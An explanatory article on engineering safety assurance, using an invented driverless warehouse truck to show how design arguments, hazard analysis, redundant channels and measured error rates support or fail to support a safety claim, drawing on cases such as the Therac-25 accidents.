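# Engineering arguments and measured error rates as evidence that AI systems are safe

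## What a claim about the safety of an AI system says

Safety assurance is the part of engineering concerned with showing that a system is safe enough to use, rather than making it safe. It developed around nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and engineers now apply it to self-driving cars, medical software and general-purpose AI models. It uses two kinds of evidence. An engineering argument is a case for a system's safety based on its design or development, without a measured failure rate. For example, if a vehicle's brakes clamp shut when the power fails, a power cut cannot leave it rolling. A measured error rate is the number of failures, in tests or in use, divided by the exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred (miles, hours, patients).

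Civil aviation requires different evidence for hardware and software, as Pai (2025) describes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Aircraft hardware has to meet numerical limits on how often it fails, while software developers have to show that they worked with a prescribed rigour, and the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for code. Machine learning fits neither approach well, because it is software that its developers expect to be wrong some of the time, and they routinely measure how often. Which kind of evidence is useful depends on the exact safety claim.

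### A warehouse truck and its claim

In an invented example, a driverless truck carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work on foot. Its camera sends images to a person detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, and the truck brakes when the detector reports someone in its path. A separate laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead and can stop the truck without the detector. Engineers call this kind of component a monitor because it checks the main system and can halt it. About 1,000 times a day, someone is in the truck's path or steps into its path, and the truck has to stop. Each of these occasions is an encounter.

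The operator wants to claim that the truck fails to stop for a person fewer than once per 100,000 encounters, which at this traffic means fewer than once per 100 days. This is better than "the truck is safe", but incomplete. A complete claim might be: "This truck model with software version 4.2, in the aisles of this warehouse with its present lighting, staff and clothing rules, fails to stop for a person in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters, and the evidence supports that bound with 95% confidence." This claim has five parts: the system and its version, the operating conditions, the harmful event, the bound and the confidence.

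The system is the whole truck, including its camera, scanner and brakes. If the claim holds only when people behave in a certain way, the system includes those people too. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes this point about airline pilots. The version matters because, in the council's words, "A modified system is a new system". If the supplier retrains the detector, the old test results are for a different system. Much of the old evidence may still apply, but someone has to check that it does.

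Operating conditions are the places, users, inputs and tasks that a system meets in use, and how often it meets each. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable on that rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put a number on the problem. Their example is a detector that may miss at most 20 stop signs in 10,000 on public streets in Germany, in a car that may at some point cross into France. Nobody can test everything outside the stated conditions, so they assume that the detector always fails there:

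$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le P(\text{miss} \mid \text{inside})\,(1 - P(\text{outside})) + P(\text{outside})$$

On this worst-case assumption, if 5 uses in 10,000 fall outside the stated conditions, the detector can still miss about 15 in 10,000 inside them without exceeding its limit. The truck reaches its limit if just one encounter in 100,000 falls outside its stated conditions, for instance during a lighting failure.

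A safety claim needs to name the harmful event because some errors do far more harm than others. The National Research Council suggests that a railway might tolerate a wrong "stop" signal once in 10,000 hours but a wrong "go" signal only once in 100 million hours. If the truck stops needlessly, it wastes a few seconds, but a missed stop can kill someone. Counting missed stops rather than injuries makes the claim cautious, because the truck can run someone over only if it fails to stop in time, and in many of those cases the person will jump aside.

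The bound is the highest rate the claim allows. Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports that bound, expressed as a probability. Two operators could both claim a bound of 1 in 100,000 for the truck, one after a week without a missed stop (7,000 encounters) and the other after three years without one (about 1.1 million). The second operator's evidence supports the bound with much higher confidence. The statistics of testing determine how many encounters a given level of confidence requires.

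Without these parts, nobody can test whether a system is "safe". Fowler's *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* quotes the standard definition of safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", which doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or where. Suppose the truck misses a stop on day 40. The operator can reply that one miss is tolerable, that the person should not have been there, or that the software has changed since. The full claim settles in advance whether each reply is valid. It also shows that the miss is only weak evidence against the claim, because a truck exactly at the bound would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one miss in 40,000 encounters.

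### Failures, hazards and rates

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a failure as the loss of a required function, or operation "in any way other than as required", according to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*. Whether a system has failed therefore depends on what was required of it. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind and aquaplaned. Its software kept reverse thrust off until both landing gears were compressed, which took nine seconds. The aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment, and a pilot died. The National Research Council notes that the software met its specification. The specification was wrong, because it treated an uncompressed landing gear as proof that the aircraft was in the air. A laser scanner that sweeps a plane at shin height could likewise meet its specification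 and never detect someone leaning out over the aisle from a shelf.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, similarly defines it as a state that leads to an accident under worst-case conditions in the environment. The truck rolling towards a person with its brakes off is a hazard, whatever the person then does.

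Engineers have two main ways to express how often a system fails. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on a given occasion when it must act, and suits protective equipment that is idle most of the time. A failure rate is the number of failures per hour or per mile, and suits equipment that works continuously. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the examples of 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the reactor protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station and 1 failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control.

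A failure rate per demand can be compared with a failure rate per hour only if one knows how often the demands come. IEC 61508 has four levels of strictness. For functions that rarely have to act, the strictest level covers failure rates from 1 in 10,000 demands down to 1 in 100,000. The truck's bound of 1 in 100,000 is at the best end of that range, but the truck has to act 1,000 times a day. If it ran round the clock and failed at that rate, it would miss about 4 stops in 10,000 hours, about forty times more than the weakest level permits for a function in frequent use.

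The standard's term "average probability of dangerous failure on demand" is misleading, because it refers to the share of time that a device is unable to act. Software that is always available but sometimes wrong would score zero. For a detector, the useful measure is the term's plain meaning, the chance of getting one demand wrong.

### Why a learned detector fails systematically

A random hardware failure, such as a laser diode burning out, happens at an unpredictable time, but the failure times of many such parts follow a probability distribution. A systematic fault is a flaw in design, code, data or training that causes failure whenever its triggering conditions recur, and only a change to the design or the process removes it. The distinction follows ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes.

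A detector that has finished learning is a fixed function. The same image produces the same answer each time, right or wrong, and for this reason Pai classes its errors as systematic. The white paper takes a different line, that all machine-learnt modelling is "stochastic by nature" and so subject to random errors. That seems right about training, where chance affects which examples the model learns from, and wrong about the finished detector. (A chatbot that draws its words at random is another matter. It can fail on a question today and answer it correctly tomorrow.)

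It is tempting to conclude that probability has no place in judging such a detector. Littlewood's reply is that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, and leaves open when the inputs that trigger it will arrive. Those arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. Pai writes the failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_x m(x)\,p(x)$$

Here $m(x)$ is 1 if the detector misses the person in input $x$ and 0 if it does not, and $p(x)$ is how often that input occurs. The detector determines $m(x)$, while the warehouse determines $p(x)$. Suppose the detector always misses people who crouch behind a half-empty pallet, and misses nobody else. In a warehouse where 1 encounter in 2,000 is of this kind, it misses somebody every other day. In a warehouse where the figure is 1 in 200,000, the same detector misses somebody every 200 days, so its miss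 rate is 100 times lower.

A similar pattern appeared in track tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which three 2023 car models with automatic emergency braking were driven at a dummy pedestrian in the dark. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow in any run in which the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, arranged much like those on road workers' clothing. A Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one. The institute does not know why the two systems failed, so the fault may or may not have come from what they learned. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that later tests by the motorists' association AAA found effects of high-visibility clothing ranging from better avoidance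 to a complete loss of detection. A fault of this sort would barely change the average error rate on a road with few such workers, but it would determine the average in a warehouse that issues such clothing to everyone.

### From accuracy to harm

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of a dataset that the model gets right. Suppose the truck's detector is 99.9% accurate and, generously, that this means it misses 1 person in 1,000. At 1,000 encounters a day, it would miss about one person a day, 100 times as many as the claim allows for the truck.

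The generous reading may well be false, because accuracy counts missed people and false alarms together. On a test set of 10,000 images, 1,000 of which contain a person, a detector that makes ten errors is 99.9% accurate. If all ten errors are misses, it has missed 1% of the people, which in the warehouse would be ten a day.

Tests on a dataset also usually give an error rate per image, while the safety claim is about the error rate per encounter, and the detector gets many images in each encounter. Pai calculates the effect for an aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs during taxiing. The target is to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. The system collects 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6, so it misses a sign only when the model fails on 7 or more images. If the model has a 10% chance of failing on each image, and the failures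 are independent, the system misses about 5 signs in 100,000, which meets the target.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the images are independent. Twelve images taken seconds apart show the same sign in the same light, and a systematic fault that hides the sign in one may hide it in all of them. In the extreme case, where all twelve succeed or fail together, the system misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the target. A model's accuracy can therefore make the system look far better or far worse than it is.

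The safety of the whole system also depends on its other parts. In Kläs and colleagues' example, a missed stop sign counts as a safety violation only if the detector also gives no warning that it may be wrong, and even a violation need not become a hazard, since the car can use other sources of information. On the truck, the scanner may detect people whom the detector misses. The truck as a whole meets its claim if the scanner misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those people, which depends on how often the two fail together. When both fail, whether someone is injured still depends on the truck's speed and load and on whether the person looks up.

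### Four kinds of claim

The truck's claim is a demanding one, and much of what people assert about the safety of AI systems is of another kind. Four kinds cover most of it, here in the truck's terms:

- A protective feature is present: the truck has a laser scanner that can stop it.
- A named failure cannot happen under stated assumptions: the truck cannot exceed walking pace with anything within three metres, provided that the scanner measures distance correctly and the brakes work.
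- This system is safer than another: the truck hits fewer people than the forklifts with human drivers that it replaces.
- Harm is rarer than a stated rate: the truck misses fewer than 1 stop in 100,000 encounters.

An inspector can quickly confirm that a feature is present, but this shows little about what the feature achieves. Knowing that all three cars on the institute's test track had emergency braking, for example, doesn't show how well it worked. A claim that something cannot happen is much stronger, but it holds only if its assumptions do. The National Research Council gives the example of a collision-avoidance system that keeps two aircraft apart at closing speeds below Mach 1, but may not do so at Mach 2 or with a third aircraft nearby.

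A comparison is attractive because it avoids having to say how much harm is acceptable, but it is easy to get wrong. In 2021 Britain's transport secretary, Grant Shapps, promoted self-driving technology on the grounds that human error plays a part in 85% of road accidents. Fowler calls this a non sequitur because it leaves out the many accidents that human drivers prevent, which an automated system would also have to prevent. Even a sound comparison doesn't show that the absolute rate of harm is acceptable, since an automated truck that hits half as many people as a reckless forklift driver may still hit too many.

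### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in given conditions. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. The rules for driverless vehicles that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 also build on safety cases, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Developers of general-purpose models are more tentative. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues criticise such developers for tending to write the argument at the end, to justify a release, when a safety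 case should accompany a system from its first design until its retirement.

The case for the truck would have the full claim at the top and, below it, test results for the detector, an analysis of braking distances, an inspection record for the scanner, and the reasoning that leads from these to 1 in 100,000. The National Research Council expects most cases to mix the two kinds of evidence, because testing alone is usually insufficient. Some cases rely almost entirely on one kind. IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), states in the introduction to its definitions that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a manufacturer claim a numerical failure target by meeting all the standard's requirements, so an engineering argument replaces a measured rate.

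## What the design of a system can show

Engineers don't design protection against dangers they haven't thought of, so an engineering argument is only as good as the list of dangers behind it. They draw up that list by hazard analysis, for which there are several methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the ways each part can fail and traces the effects on the system. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and traces its possible causes. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands that people and machines give each other.

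### From the parts upward

In an FMEA, engineers take each component in turn, list the ways it can fail, and work out what the whole system would do in each case. A few rows for the warehouse truck might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | What the truck does |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Sends no image | The controller detects the missing signal and stops the truck |
| Camera | Keeps sending the last image | The detector keeps reporting an empty aisle, and only the scanner can stop the truck |
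| Laser scanner | Loses power | A relay opens and the truck stops |
| Brake springs | Lose tension | The truck stops late or not at all |

FMEA is good at finding failures like the weak brake springs, where a single fault leads directly to a hazard because there is no safeguard against it. Finding the frozen image is also useful, because a simple check that the image's timestamp is advancing would catch it.

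FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it misses combinations of failures. It also works better for parts that break than for parts that can be wrong without being broken. Engineers can add a row for "detector misses a person", but that doesn't identify which people it will miss, and the possible triggers are endless. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), a talk about robots in logistics centres, makes the same criticism of the classical machinery standards, which rest on the assumption that engineers can list the faults in advance. According to the talk, this is untrue of learned systems at large scale.

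### From the accident downward

A fault tree starts with the accident, or the hazard that precedes it. The engineers ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and continue until they reach events to which they can attach a number. Causes that are each sufficient meet at an OR gate, and causes that must occur together meet at an AND gate. If the events are independent, the probabilities combine as follows:

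$$P_{\text{AND}} = P_A\,P_B \qquad\qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1-(1-P_A)(1-P_B)$$

For the truck, the top event is "fails to stop for a person". It happens if the brakes fail, or if the detector and the scanner both miss the person. Suppose the brakes fail in 1 encounter in a million, and the detector and the scanner each miss 1 person in 1,000. The AND gate gives 1 in a million for a double miss, and the OR gate gives about 2 in a million for the top event. That is one-fifth of the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000.

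The tree shows that failed brakes can cause an accident on their own, while a failed detector can't. But it contains only the causes that somebody thought of. Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) proposes using such trees to calculate the risks of self-driving vehicles, and lists unknown triggering conditions among the things a tree may lack. For software and learned components, it rejects single failure probabilities in favor of histograms of how their failure rates vary.

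The numbers in a fault tree can also be baseless. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, and a turntable had to move a filter into the beam to weaken it. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, killing some patients and seriously injuring others.

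*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a fault tree that AECL drew up in March 1983. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion, without justifying either number. The analysis explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, so the figures apparently covered only faults in the computer's hardware.

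After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty microswitch on the turntable. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". Four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner think that software probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well. If so, the 100,000-fold improvement AECL calculated was for a part that had not caused the accident.

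When AECL repeated the analysis after the accidents, it gave every software event the same failure rate, 1 in 10,000 hours, based on the software's past performance. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. But it agrees with AECL that, despite these numbers, the fault trees were useful for showing which failures could cause an overdose alone and which only in combination. The new analysis led to recommendations for ten hardware changes, the most important being safeguards that would work even if the software failed.

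### Accidents in which nothing fails

FMEA and fault trees both look for failures, but Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that many accidents happen while every component is meeting its requirements. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software was designed to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs signalled that it had landed. The legs also produced false signals when they unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the ground.

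Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) divides STPA into four steps. For the truck, they would go roughly like this:

1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss is an injured person, and the hazard is the truck moving towards someone who is too close for it to stop.
2. Draw the control structure. The warehouse's fleet software sends the truck to pallets, the truck's controller operates the motor and brakes, and a supervisor can restart a stopped truck. The drawing includes the information that each of them receives.
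3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, or to give it too early, too late or for too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

One of the truck's commands switches the scanner off. The truck needs this command to drive its forks under a pallet, because the scanner stops it for any obstacle. The command is unsafe if someone is standing where the pallet should be. For example, the fleet software could send it when the truck reaches the pallet's recorded position, even though a worker has just moved the pallet and is still standing there. The scanner, the controller and the fleet software all work as specified, and only the detector is left to protect the worker. An FMEA would probably not include this case, because there is no failure to list.

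The supervisor's restart command is another candidate, because if the truck stops dozens of times a day for no reason, the supervisor will learn to restart it without looking. The Therac-25 similarly paused so often that operators routinely pressed "P" to proceed. In Hamilton the display showed "no dose" after each pause, and the operator pressed the key four times. A technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a normal single dose is around 200.

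According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, in less time. They are the method's leading proponents, and the presentations they cite come from workshops on STPA, so their claim seems to call for some skepticism. STPA also depends heavily on what the analysts can imagine. Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because beginners get stuck there and partly to give analysts a way to check for gaps. STPA produces no probabilities, so it can show that the truck might drive at a worker with its scanner off, but not how often this would happen.

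### What each design measure supports

The most thorough response to a hazard is to remove it. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) describes how container terminals traditionally kept automated machines away from other traffic and from workers on foot. The warehouse could likewise fence off the truck's aisles. This would support a claim that a named failure cannot happen under stated assumptions, namely that the truck cannot run anyone over if the fence is intact and nobody is inside it. But someone will eventually climb in to fetch a fallen box, and the operator bought this truck to work alongside people.

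Limiting speed or force makes a hazard less harmful but doesn't remove it. Suppose the truck and its load never weigh more than a tonne, and its gearing prevents it from exceeding 0.3 metres per second. The energy of a collision, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, is then at most 45 joules, compared with 2,000 joules at 2 metres per second. This limit holds even if the detector misses every person, so retraining the detector, changing the staff's uniforms or losing half the lights would not affect it.

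Design arguments are strongest when they rest on physical limits, because those limits hold whatever the model's error rate is. Physical limits also support a claim that something cannot happen, and an inspector can check most of the assumptions with a scale and a stopwatch and by seeing whether the floor slopes. The speed limit shows that each collision would be mild, but not that missed stops are rare. Even a slow truck can crush someone against a wall, so it would also need a limit on how hard it can push. The slow truck would take nearly seven times as long over each journey as one moving at 2 metres per second, so the operator may well not want it.

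An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, a switch on a gate can cut the power to the truck's motor whenever the gate is open. Some of the best evidence for interlocks comes from the Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25. It contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to two Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, but it had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and the error injured nobody. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

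An interlock supports a claim that a particular accident cannot happen, if the interlock works and its designers chose the right condition. It can also hide faults. Nobody discovered the Therac-20's software error until after the Therac-25 accidents, so years of safe use with interlocks were weak evidence of how the software would behave without them.

A system can fail safely only if it has a safe state to go to. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions a railway control system around Gothenburg that runs two separately written programs and turns the signals red if they disagree. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnects the system that moves the slats and flaps, which is acceptable because the crew can still land the aircraft without it. The truck can stop, which is safe unless it is blocking a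 fire exit.

This measure can support the claim that the truck never keeps moving after a detected failure, but it doesn't cover failures that go undetected. The controller can detect that the camera has lost power. But if the detector reports an empty aisle when somebody is standing in it, the controller has no indication of a fault and the truck drives on.

An independent monitor is meant to deal with that case. The truck's scanner uses different information from the detector and does a much simpler job. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises discussions at a 2024 seminar, where experts thought it unlikely that anyone would be able to model neural networks formally but saw a role for rigorous models of monitors. An operator may therefore be able to prove things about the scanner's software that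 nobody could prove about the detector.

By itself, the presence of a scanner shows only that the truck has a protective feature. With assumptions about the scanner's distance measurements and the truck's brakes, it can also support the claim that the truck never exceeds walking pace when anything is within three metres. None of these five measures can show that the truck is safer than a forklift with a human driver, since that depends on how often human drivers hit people. To claim fewer than 1 missed stop in 100,000, the operator needs to know how often the scanner fails when the detector has also failed.

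### Do the two components fail together?

Engineers call the detector and the scanner two channels, because either can stop the truck without the other. Nuclear plants commonly have parallel channels of this sort, each able to shut the reactor down, as Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, describe. The usual argument for the truck would be:

1. The truck fails to stop only if both channels miss the person.
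2. The detector misses 1 person in 1,000.
3. The scanner misses 1 person in 1,000.
4. The channels fail independently, so that one missing a person makes the other no more likely to miss them.
5. Therefore the truck fails to stop for 1 person in 1,000,000.

The opening premise leaves out whatever the channels share, such as the brakes, the power supply and the wiring. Leveson and Thomas describe a manufacturer that had calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two malfunctioned within two weeks. The same malfunction shut down the unit that powered the system meant to draw the smoke away. Shared parts are at least visible on a wiring diagram, and the operator can measure the two miss rates, but the independence premise is much harder to justify.

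Suppose that 1% of encounters are hard. Each channel misses 0.01% of people in easy encounters and 9.01% in hard ones, so each misses 1 person in 1,000 overall, just as the argument says:

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.0901 = 0.001$$

Suppose also that within each group the channels really do fail independently. The probability that both miss is then

$$0.99 \times 0.0001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.0901^2 \approx 0.00008$$

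This is about 8 in 100,000, which is 80 times the figure in the argument and eight times the truck's target. At 1,000 encounters a day, the truck would fail to stop for somebody about every 12 days, while its operator expected almost three years between failures.

In this example, the same encounters are hard for both channels, although neither affects the other. When someone steps out from behind a steel rack a metre ahead, neither the camera nor the laser could have detected them earlier. About nine in ten of the detector's misses happen in hard encounters, so when it misses someone, the scanner has about an 8% chance of missing them too, compared with 0.1% on average.

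Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this reasoning to separately written programs. The more the difficulty of the inputs varies, the more often the programs fail together, even if their authors never met. If $q$ is the chance that a channel fails on a given type of input, and is the same for both channels, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar{q}^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(q)$$

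where $\bar{q}$ is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every encounter is equally hard, so in any real warehouse the independence assumption is too optimistic for two channels that struggle with the same things.

The two channels together miss far fewer people if different encounters are hard for each. Suppose that 1% of encounters are hard for the detector only and another 1% are hard for the scanner only. Each channel still misses 1 person in 1,000, but both miss only about 2 people in 10 million, a fifth of the rate expected if their misses were independent. This is the reason to pair a camera with a laser, since a dark aisle impairs the camera but hardly affects the scanner. Pairing them doesn't help with people hidden behind racks, where a barrier at the end of each rack might do more than a better scanner. If barriers cut the hard encounters in the original example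 from 1% to 0.1%, both channels would miss about 8 people in a million, just inside the target.

### Independently written programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities work separately from the same specification, for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

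Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

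Some of the shared faults were simple mistakes in geometry. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They cautioned that the result might not apply widely, since it came from one problem and from programs of about 1,000 lines at most. They also said it did not show that using several versions is pointless.

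In 1997, Les Hatton concluded from Knight and Leveson's data that a majority vote among three programs was 5 to 9 times more reliable on average than a single program (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). That is a large benefit for a system where failures are expensive. But if the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, the vote would have been more than 600 times more reliable. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the benefit of diversity roughly a hundredfold.

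Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Coding agents running 23 different models produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification referred to the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language helped surprisingly little, and 81 pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

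Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one.

These experiments concern ordinary programs, but they suggest that a second neural network, trained by another team on similar images, would be a poor monitor for the truck's detector, because the two would probably have trouble detecting many of the same people. A different sensor would probably be better, but that still needs evidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at very low failure rates no experiment can establish that failures are independent, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. The truck's target is modest enough that its operator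 can test for joint failures directly. The safety-case templates of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), written for autonomous systems with learned components, include a separate claim to justify combining several safeguards in a monitor, and the evidence about joint failures belongs under that claim.

### Why safety margins carry over poorly

An engineer who needs a bridge to carry 10 tonnes can design it to carry 30. The margin covers corrosion, fatigue, variation in the steel and mistakes in the calculations. It works because there is an identifiable stress, the load, and because the bridge responds to it smoothly, so a bridge that holds 30 tonnes will also hold 10. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally has neither property. It fails on particular combinations of events, which need not be extreme. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program whose counter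 cannot go above 65,535. It gives the right answer 65,535 times in a row and then a wrong one.

The case is less clear for a learned detector. Its average error rate probably does rise fairly smoothly as the light fades, so testing it in an aisle darker than any in the warehouse makes some sense. But the average is a poor guide to whether it will detect a particular person, and what makes someone easier for a human to see may not help a machine, as with the reflective strips in the IIHS tests. So a detector that passes a test that looks harder to a human may still fail one that looks easier.

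The operator can build in another kind of margin by making the truck brake when the detector estimates a 10% chance that someone is there, rather than 50%. The truck will then brake for more of the people the detector is unsure about, but it will also make more needless stops. It still won't brake for a person if the detector estimates a near-zero chance that someone is there.

Margins work normally for the truck's physical parts. If the truck needs two metres to stop and always has four, it can still stop in time with worn brakes, a heavy load or a detection that comes half a second late, but the extra two metres don't help if neither channel detects the person at all.

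## What development standards and proofs can show

Any protection that relies on software, including the truck's monitor, works only if the software does what its designers intended. A large program has too many possible paths for anyone to follow them all, so suppliers often argue from the way they developed it:

1. The team followed good practice. It reviewed each change, tested each requirement and kept records of both.
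2. The software therefore contains few faults.
3. It therefore rarely fails.

An auditor can check the argument's premise, that the developers followed good practice, from documents before the truck is driven. Good practice plausibly leads to fewer faults, but it is hard to say how many fewer. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that some practices eliminate certain kinds of fault completely. One is sound static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it. But engineers usually know very little about how much such practices improve reliability even on average, and generally nothing about what they contributed to a particular system.

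Inferring rare failures from few faults is less reliable, because the failure rate also depends on how often the triggering conditions arise. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A program with 100 such faults would fail about once in 50 years, while a program with a single fault triggered by anyone wearing a reflective vest could fail every day.

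### What compliance with a standard means

Under DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, developers have to meet a list of objectives. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more objectives there are, and the more of them someone independent has to check. The strictest level covers programs that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, for which the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours. However, DO-178C, as Daniels and Tudor quote it, includes a warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". It also offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from features of the code or its development, on the grounds that the methods available at the time "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

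In IEC 61508, the failure rate that a function needs to achieve determines which of four levels applies to it, and the level determines which development practices the standard recommends. The maximum failure rate at each level is a tenth of that at the level below.

It is unclear whether a supplier that has used all the practices for the strictest level can justifiably claim that its software fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that the people who depend on IEC 61508 still had no agreement about what following it shows. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, quote two other sceptics. Felix Redmill regarded the choice of practices for each level as a set of value judgements, and thought developers could follow the practices carefully without achieving the level. John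 McDermid thought the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive.

Habli and colleagues propose adding an argument about the product. A record that two engineers reviewed the truck's braking code is evidence about the review. To connect it to the truck's safety, the supplier has to say which dangerous behaviour the reviewers were looking for, how they would have recognised it, and what other evidence shows that it is absent. This makes the gap between the review and the truck's safety easier to see and criticise, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

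Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article argues that good development practice is evidence that software may be free of faults, but not that it fails less often than some particular non-zero rate. Most recommended practices aim to avoid faults, remove them or prove that there are none. Software without faults never fails, but if some faults remain, the practices give little indication of how often the software will fail.

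### What twenty successes are worth

A supplier might answer that its method has a good record. Suppose it has used the method for 20 earlier truck controllers, and all of them met their reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how much this should reassure the next customer.

Let $p$ be the chance that a product of the method meets its target. The customer knows nothing else about the method, so before looking at the record it treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A method with success chance $p$ succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $p^n$. A run of successes therefore gives more weight to high values of $p$, and the chance of success next time is the weighted average:

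$$P(\text{success next time}) = \frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^n\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

With 20 successes this is 21/22, which leaves about a 4.5% chance that the new controller misses its target. To reduce that to 1 in 1,000, the supplier would need 998 successes and no failures. (The 4.5% is the chance that the controller is worse than its target, which might mean slightly worse or a thousand times worse. It is not the chance of running someone over.)

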